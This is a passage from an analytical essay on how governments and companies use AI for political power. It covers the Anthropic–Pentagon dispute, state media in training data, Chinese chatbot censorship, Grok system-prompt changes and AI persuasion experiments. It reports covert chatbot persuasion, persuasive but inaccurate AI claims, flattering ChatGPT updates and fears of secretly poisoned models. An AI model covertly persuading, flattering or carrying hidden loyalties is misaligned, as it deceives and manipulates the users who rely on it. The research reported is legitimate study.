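In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can, for example, buy location data from brokers without a warrant. Each record may show little, but AI could combine millions of them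 into a detailed account of where people go and whom they meet.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. three days later to accept.

That deadline comes from press reports at the time; the judgment gives 5:00. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

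The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors not to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the determination, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

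The department's explanation changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no such access, the government's lawyers argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. This fear is much like Forethought's concern about secret loyalties, and it is reasonable in principle because a developer could do it. But the department tests each version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. The government's only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

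Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law that Congress wrote to deal with sabotage by adversaries. She rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional authority. Her ruling blocked the designation, the federal ban and the contractor boycott, but left the department free to choose another supplier. She therefore did not decide who should set limits on military AI.

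### The second ruling

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to such exclusions go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld this one two to one on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
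|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The government may not enforce the designation, the federal ban or the contractor boycott | The department may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority read this to include a supplier that openly restricts what its product does. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading turns ordinary licensing terms into a security threat. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion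 by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts reached opposite conclusions about retaliation from the same events. The majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept giving it work. The department acted only when negotiations failed. But Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and a public criticism, so the timing alone doesn't show which one the department was reacting to. The stronger evidence of retaliation is that Michael complained in his memo about Anthropic's behaviour in the press, and that the boycott went far beyond what the department needed to keep Claude off its own systems.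 The Washington court was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the exclusion stands for now. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

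### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argues that voters choose the president, the president commands the armed forces, and no company should have a "veto power" over military decisions. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. If several suppliers set different rules, commanders could also be unsure what their software would do in an emergency. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the department could telephone to ask for an exception to one of its limits, which would be impractical in a war. The appeals court also took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model could make an operation fail.

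Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. It argued that a developer knows best what its model can do reliably and should be free not to sell it for other purposes. A company that refuses also warns the public, as Nixon's attorney general did. But a supplier can also refuse for bad reasons, and a company powerful enough to block an abusive government could block a legitimate one too.

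The argument for letting an elected government decide how to use AI is weakest where that use could affect whether voters can remove the government. Winning the last election is not a good enough reason to let a president decide alone whether to put Americans under mass surveillance. It is a better reason to let the president decide how to fight a foreign army, although autonomous weapons built for a foreign war could later be used at home.

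One company's refusal may not achieve much. Other AI developers accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers to protect against secret loyalties, but this also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that objects. If the replacement would lose billions of dollars of business by objecting too, its directors will be slow to follow Anthropic's example.

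A third view is that legislators should set the limits, so that they bind every supplier and president. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues that Congress should do this in the defence bill for 2027. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in summer 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that one provision, from Senator Mark Kelly, would ensure that humans keep authority over the use of lethal force. The department already has a policy requiring appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

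Legislation has more democratic authority than a company's terms of service, and "all lawful uses" would restrict the department much more if the law were specific. But Congress moves slowly, and a president whose party controls it may be able to block limits or repeal them. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so inspectors, congressional committees with access to classified records, and the department's own staff would have to find any violations.

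## Controlling what chatbots and news feeds say

The companies that sell AI to governments also run chatbots that answer the public's questions about those governments. Social media companies decide which posts people see first. Anyone who can influence these systems gains cultural power. A government may not need to own a company, or even contact it, to influence its systems.

### Where someone can change an answer

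Suppose that, the day after a large protest, someone asks a chatbot whether the protesters were violent. The answer depends on four things. The model's training data, the text it learned from, shapes what it associates with the government and its opponents. Post-training affects how it handles political questions and which ones it refuses. The system prompt might include instructions to avoid the subject or distrust certain newspapers. Finally, the model finished training before the protest, so it has to search the web, and its answer depends on which pages the search returns. If the person opens a social media app instead, a ranking algorithm determines which of thousands of posts about the protest appear at the top.

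| Point of control | Who has access | Cost of a change | Can outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone who can fill the open web with text | High, but little extra for a state that already funds its own media | Partly: researchers can search public datasets, but leading developers keep theirs secret |
| Post-training | The developer, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Some computing power and days or weeks of work | By comparing answers across models, though this rarely proves intent |
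| System prompt | The company that runs the chatbot | Almost nothing | Only if the company publishes the prompt or users extract it |
| Retrieved sources | The search provider, publishers, and governments that can block websites | Low for the provider, higher for a publisher | Often, because many chatbots list their sources, but not what they left out |
| Feed ranking | The platform | Low | With difficulty, because every user sees a different feed |

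A government facing an upheaval may have only weeks to respond, so it would benefit most from controlling system prompts, search results and feed rankings. Training data takes years to influence and contains nothing about the latest events, but its effects are probably the hardest to notice or undo.

### State media in the training data

Developers train models on huge collections of web pages. Governments add to these collections whenever they publish free news, whether or not they have AI in mind. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in China in *State media control influences large language models*. They compared about 730,000 articles that the state had either scripted for newspapers or distributed through a Communist Party study app with a public collection of Chinese web pages. They found long stretches of matching text in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection,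 which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of this text.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving the open-weight model Llama 2 extra training on Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web pages and unscripted state news had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles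 it answered that China is a democracy.

The experiment shows that state media can shift a model, but it does not show how far state media has shifted commercial models, which learn from far more text. Waight and colleagues therefore asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that were not about China.

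The pattern extends beyond China. The study covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language than in English if the country had little press freedom. Messing, who co-wrote the study, repeated the comparison with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The correlation could have other causes, since citizens of countries with little press freedom may sincerely like their government or avoid criticising it online. But if fear keeps them from criticising it, the government has still shaped the training data.

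The change in English-language training data is more ambiguous. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that government-controlled outlets provided 39% of state media pages in English web collections in 2013 and 93% in 2025. But state media fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Their share of state media pages jumped starting in late 2024, mainly because independent public broadcasters stopped letting web crawlers copy their sites. These figures also count Voice of America and other US government broadcasters as controlled, although they were given that label only in 2025. Under the 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

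Governments have much more influence in small languages. State media provide 17.8% of web pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and controlled outlets account for about three-fifths of each. A government that barely affects answers in English could therefore strongly affect the answers its own citizens get.

State media can also reach chatbots through web searches. Li and colleagues asked four older models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and gave them different sources to read. State media moved the answers towards the publishing country's claims, and outlets writing in English for foreigners had the strongest effect. Mixing the state media of all the countries involved made answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate when measured against Wikipedia, which is itself open to dispute on such questions.

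*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found no overall preference for state media in seven AI systems. But when users asked in their national language, the systems cited the country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as its commercial outlets with the same traffic, based on 2,961 citations in 16 countries. The systems cited state outlets roughly in proportion to their audience, and commercial outlets much less than that. Paywalls and blocked crawlers could explain part of the gap. If so, newspapers that shut out AI companies to protect their income are also leaving the government's version of events with less competition.

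### Chinese rules and Chinese models

China's government also regulates chatbots directly. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The internet regulator audits companies and makes them change models whose answers to political questions it considers poor.

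Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Users who have never heard of Liu have no reason to doubt such an answer, whereas a refusal at least alerts them that something is missing.

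Censored training data cannot fully explain these results. The Chinese models also refused often in English, and the differences between languages were smaller than those between Chinese and foreign models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused much less often. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect. This fits with companies censoring their models to comply, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

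In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test on newer models. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government between versions of each request. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in China.

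| Share of requests refused, in English | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

American models also treated China differently, perhaps because organising there can be dangerous for the user.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% of organising requests even when the aim was to support the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. During an upheaval, such models would be least helpful to citizens trying to organise.

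Counting only refusals understates the control, because the models also deflected political requests, for example by sending the user to official channels. They did this for 23% of requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Liu and colleagues concluded that general caution could not explain the pattern. They could not tell whether it came from developers avoiding risk under unclear rules, safety training on related subjects, or the training data.

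It also matters whether the censorship is in the model or in a separate filter that the company runs around it, because only censorship in the model travels with every copy. The evidence suggests that DeepSeek uses both:

- *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that a DeepSeek filter blocked five ordinary financial questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, because its annual report quotes Xi Jinping.
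- *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers on China, but that a copy hosted by Amazon did not.
- *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship carried over to smaller models trained on its output, which a filter alone could not cause.

Outsiders can inspect and retrain a model if its weights are public. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 linked to Chinese government positions. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 in 2025 to remove the censorship and released the result. People who use DeepSeek's own app cannot do either. The problem persists in newer models. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving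 claims critical of China. For ten of the nineteen models tested, the drop was less than 10 percentage points.

### X's feed and political opinions

Researchers can compare chatbots by asking them the same question, but each person's feed is different, so studying feeds requires volunteers. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users of X in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either a chronological or an algorithmic feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts a user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders these posts and adds others. The researchers worked without X's help, and 4,965 people finished the study.

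Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, less favourably. Across all the political questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Switching did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

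Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, which led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following those accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only tested turning the algorithm off, found no political effects. A law giving users an off switch therefore might not undo much of what an algorithm had already done.

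The main result comes from about 1,200 people who, unlike most X users, had already chosen the chronological feed. The study also does not show that Elon Musk, who bought the platform in 2022, tilted the feed on purpose. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the platform, then called Twitter, introduced it in 2016. An algorithm designed to hold people's attention may favour whichever side gets more reactions. The company had published the algorithm's source code a few months before the experiment, but to find out what people were seeing, the researchers still needed hundreds of volunteers to install a browser extension.

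### Interventions by Western companies and officials

Western governments have also tried to influence what platforms show. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote to Congress in 2024 that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressured the company to remove some posts about COVID-19. The administration said it had encouraged responsible action to protect public health. That year the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to such contacts because the plaintiffs had not shown they were entitled to sue, so it did not decide whether they were lawful.

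Companies have made politically charged changes of their own. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced images such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where that made no sense.

In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line, and an executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July, the company instructed Grok not to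 avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI apologised and removed the instructions it blamed.

Users noticed these changes quickly because the results were strange, but smaller shifts are harder to see. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under different versions of its prompt and found that by July 2025 xAI's changes had moved more than half the answers to the right. The newspaper could run this test only because xAI had published the prompts, which most of its competitors had not done.

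In October 2025 Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of its 885,279 articles. About 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and most of these were very similar to the originals. Articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more. Among articles without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia's sources were also less reliable according to ratings from outside Wikipedia, which matters because Musk's supporters would not accept Wikipedia's editors as neutral judges. Triedman works part-time for a branch of the foundation behind Wikipedia.

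*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles. Where Grokipedia diverged sharply from Wikipedia, the news outlets it cited most were further to the right, mainly in articles on history, religion, literature and art. So Grokipedia shifts the coverage of some of the subjects that matter most to cultural power, though it does not rewrite everything to suit its owner.

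The two encyclopedias also handle corrections differently. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, while Grokipedia's readers submit suggestions, which an AI accepts or rejects. The Cornell Review's *Musk Launches Grokipedia, an AI-written Encyclopedia* reports that the AI accepted three uncontroversial changes within seven minutes. However, the company that owns Grokipedia also controls this AI.

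### The US order on ideological bias

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of a distorting ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it cites image generators that changed the race of the Founding Fathers.

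Supporters can point to good evidence that models already leaned left. David Rozado (2024) gave 24 conversational models eleven political orientation tests, and most came out left of centre. Models that had not yet been through post-training averaged near the centre, which suggests that developers had introduced the lean, perhaps by accident. But these unfinished models often gave incoherent answers, so this result may not mean much. In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and saw most models as leaning left. Democrats often agreed.

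Both methods have weaknesses. Political tests limit models to a list of answers, and other researchers have found that models often respond differently when they can write freely. Surveys of users measure perceived bias, and an accurate answer can look biased if the facts favour one side. Still, these weaknesses probably do not explain all of the measured lean. A government also has a legitimate interest in not buying biased software.

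The order is also much milder than China's rules. It applies only to government purchases, requires no approval before a public launch, and lets suppliers comply partly by disclosing their system prompts and test results. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

Officials could use this power to entrench themselves, because they judge whether a supplier is neutral on subjects that include the officials themselves. A later administration with different politics would inherit the same power. Publishing agencies' tests and letting suppliers challenge decisions in court would reduce this risk under any administration.

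### Whether chatbots restore the authority of experts

Newspapers, broadcasters and universities once largely controlled which claims reached a mass audience. Social media weakened that control, and the philosopher Dan Williams argues that chatbots may restore some of it. Developers train their models on a lot of expert writing and want the answers to be accurate, since few businesses would pay for a model that gets medicine or law wrong. Chatbots therefore tend to repeat what experts agree on, and they can explain it patiently to people who don't read academic papers.

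Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) studied users on X who asked Grok or Perplexity's chatbot to check whether posts were true. Both chatbots rated posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. This suggests that Musk's control of Grok had not made its answers reliably favor his own side, though conservatives may see the result as more evidence of bias.

Critics doubt that chatbots will keep deferring to experts. Grok's history shows that an owner can at least try to change what a chatbot treats as credible. Companies also compete for users, who often prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it made the chatbot too flattering. If people choose chatbots that share their politics, as many already do with newspapers, the result could look more like partisan television than a return to expert authority.

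The research on training data raises another problem for Williams's argument. A model learns which sources are common and appear authoritative, but those sources are not always correct. In English, it can draw on many universities and newspapers that disagree with each other and with governments. In a language where the state supplies much of the text, a chatbot could present the government's claims in the same calm, expert tone it uses in English.

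Even if Williams is right, restoring expert authority would help only some incumbents. Health agencies, central banks and established newspapers would gain influence. A president or platform owner who had won support by attacking such institutions would lose influence, and would have a reason to build a rival chatbot or pressure the companies that run existing ones.

### When many people write with the same model

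Cultural power also depends on which ideas and ways of speaking seem normal. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative themselves, but those stories were more similar to each other than the stories written without AI.

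Post-training may be partly responsible for chatbots making people's writing more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with a model that had not been post-trained, or with one that had. Only the post-trained model made the essays significantly more alike. This could be because developers reward the kinds of answers that most raters like, which discourages unusual ones.

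The narrowing can also favour one culture. In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. AI suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. This can happen without any government or company intending it. But if millions of people came to rely on a few models, an owner who wanted to change what seemed normal could influence a great deal of writing at once. That influence would be less noticeable than the persuasion campaigns that AI also makes possible.

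Nobody has shown such an effect across a whole society. The experiments used short tasks and usually a single model, whereas people outside the laboratory use different models, edit the results and read things no AI wrote. Earlier technologies, from school textbooks to national television, also made people's language more alike. To measure what AI adds, researchers would need to track how varied the arguments are in, say, letters to newspapers over many years, and compare places that adopted the same chatbot at different times.

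## Using AI to change political opinions

An elite can also use AI to argue with people directly. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) argues that if persuasion became cheap, a ruling elite may prefer a public that is split almost evenly to one where it has won over nearly everyone.

### Why an elite might want a divided public

In Kunievsky's model, a country repeatedly chooses between two policies, such as open and closed borders. Each time, the elite learns which policy it wants, but can enact it only if at least half the public agrees. The elite can first pay to change people's minds, at a cost that rises steeply with the share of people it persuades. It doesn't know which policy it will want next time.

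Suppose 51% of voters support open borders and the elite now wants to close them. To bring support down to 49%, it has to change the minds of 2% of voters. If 80% had supported open borders, it would have to persuade 31%. In Kunievsky's simulations, the cost grows with the square of the share of voters persuaded, so persuading 31% would cost about 240 times as much as persuading 2%.

An elite that may change its mind therefore benefits from a public near an even split. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards 50%. It may move opinion towards 50% even when a large majority already agrees with it, because a small shift now costs little and makes a later reversal easier. As persuasion costs fall, opinion moves towards 50% faster. Polarisation here means an even split over a policy, which doesn't require people to hate each other.

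Rival elites have a reason to do the opposite. If an opponent will govern next, that opponent can easily reverse a 51 to 49 majority. Suppose each elite values getting its preferred policy at 100, and moving opinion by x percentage points costs x²/4. Overturning a 70% majority means moving opinion 20 points, which costs 100, so the opponent would gain nothing by doing it. The current leader may therefore build a majority of that size, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock".

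| Cost of moving opinion by x points | Furthest a rival would move it | Majority that is safe from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| x²/4 | 20 points | 70% |
| x²/16 | 40 points | 90% |
| x²/36 | 60 points | None |

If AI cut the cost of persuasion to a ninth, as in the last row, a rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support, so building a consensus would offer no protection. In Kunievsky's simulations with cheap persuasion, both elites push opinion back towards an even split.

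These results depend on several assumptions. The elite has to be unsure what policies it will want, since a party that always wants low taxes gains nothing from a public it can easily turn against low taxes. The cost of persuasion also has to rise faster than the number of people persuaded. If persuading 10% of voters cost ten times as much as persuading 1%, the elite could wait to persuade them until it wanted a different policy. Finally, opinion in the model changes only when an elite pays to change it. Real opinion also shifts with prices and scandals, so a sensible leader would want a safety margin.

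The model also leaves out protest. People in it can block a policy by disagreeing, but they never strike, riot or refuse orders. A government facing large protests would have good reason to fear opposition from half the country, so the argument applies better to a secure government planning ahead than to a threatened one.

### AI against expert persuaders

Kunievsky assumes that elites can persuade people and that AI makes this cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade, using experiments that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. The policy conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

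| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

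The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate. A government could therefore lie without losing much persuasive power, at least until somebody exposed the lies.

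In another experiment, AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. An incumbent could time a campaign for polling day, but to keep people's consent, it would have to keep persuading them.

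### Covert persuasion in everyday use

The people in those experiments had agreed to discuss politics for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to what a company or government might try in secret. The researchers built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else kept the unmodified chatbot for another eight weeks, after which some had one openly persuasive conversation.

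Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. A clearer result came from a scale combining three questions, which showed a covert effect about a tenth as large as the open one.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to argue about basic income. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject because it fits into conversations about work and money, and after five of the eight weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned.

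Users whose earlier chats had offered more openings received over twice as many covert arguments as users with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further, so low exposure does not explain everything. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. But even among users who had given the chatbot a chance to argue covertly in the day before that survey, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

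Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder might change more minds, but it would also be easier to catch. But the experiment tested only a restrained change to the system prompt. An owner who also controlled post-training or the sources a chatbot retrieves might be more effective, especially over several years.

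### The cost of changing a vote

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for between $48 and $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. The journal version puts the chatbot range at $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

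These figures make chatbots look cheaper largely because of two assumptions. In the experiment, chatbots and videos had each moved opinion by about 5 points when it was measured a month later. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive in the real world, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation used the lowest, 1%. At 5 cents a view, that gives $100 per persuaded voter. The calculation also assumed that the chatbots' whole effect would survive. If the median answer for video is right, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot.

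Chatbots have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer ones were more persuasive than campaign advertisements when people had to watch the ad or talk to the chatbot. Chatbots moved support by 20 points on college fees for illegal immigrants, compared with 14 for an ad, and by 14 points on the minimum wage, compared with 6.

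Even a more persuasive chatbot can only change the opinions of people who talk to it. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering $1 for a conversation with their chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, if a government showed the same offer to a million people, about 8,800 would talk to its chatbot. If each conversation worked as well as the open one in the basic income study, the government would gain about 1,900 supporters, or 0.2% of the people it tried to reach. If the effect then faded as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, fewer than 300 of those supporters would be left after several months. People who accept such an offer may also care more about politics and have firmer views than most.

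Campaigns are looking for ways to reach people who would never open a political chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns that use AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Texts can reach these people, but a conversation starts only if they reply.

Incumbents may find it easier than challengers to change political opinions with AI, because citizens already have to contact the government about taxes, benefits and passports. A chatbot on those services would not need advertising, although people who came to renew a passport might resent political remarks. The companies that build the models could gain power too. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every side had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for.

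### Covert campaigns and false agreement

Governments can also hire contractors to influence people secretly. One of the best-documented examples is GoLaxy, a Chinese company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two Vanderbilt University researchers found 399 pages of its internal documents, which The New York Times first reported on in August 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

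In public, GoLaxy offers to gather data and analyse public sentiment. In the documents, it claims that its "Smart Propaganda System" can reshape opinion on behalf of the Chinese government. As Lawfare describes it, the system collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles of people and generates fake personas. The AI Incident Database (2025) lists three reported campaigns:

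- In 2020, GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong to counter opposition to the new National Security Law.
- In 2022 and 2023, it allegedly used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's Zero Covid policy.
- Around Taiwan's election of January 2024, it recommended messages to weaken the governing Democratic Progressive Party.

The Hong Kong campaign is the closest example of an incumbent using AI during an upheaval, because the authorities were suppressing a mass protest movement. But it took place more than two years before ChatGPT, and it reportedly involved mostly tracking people rather than talking with them.

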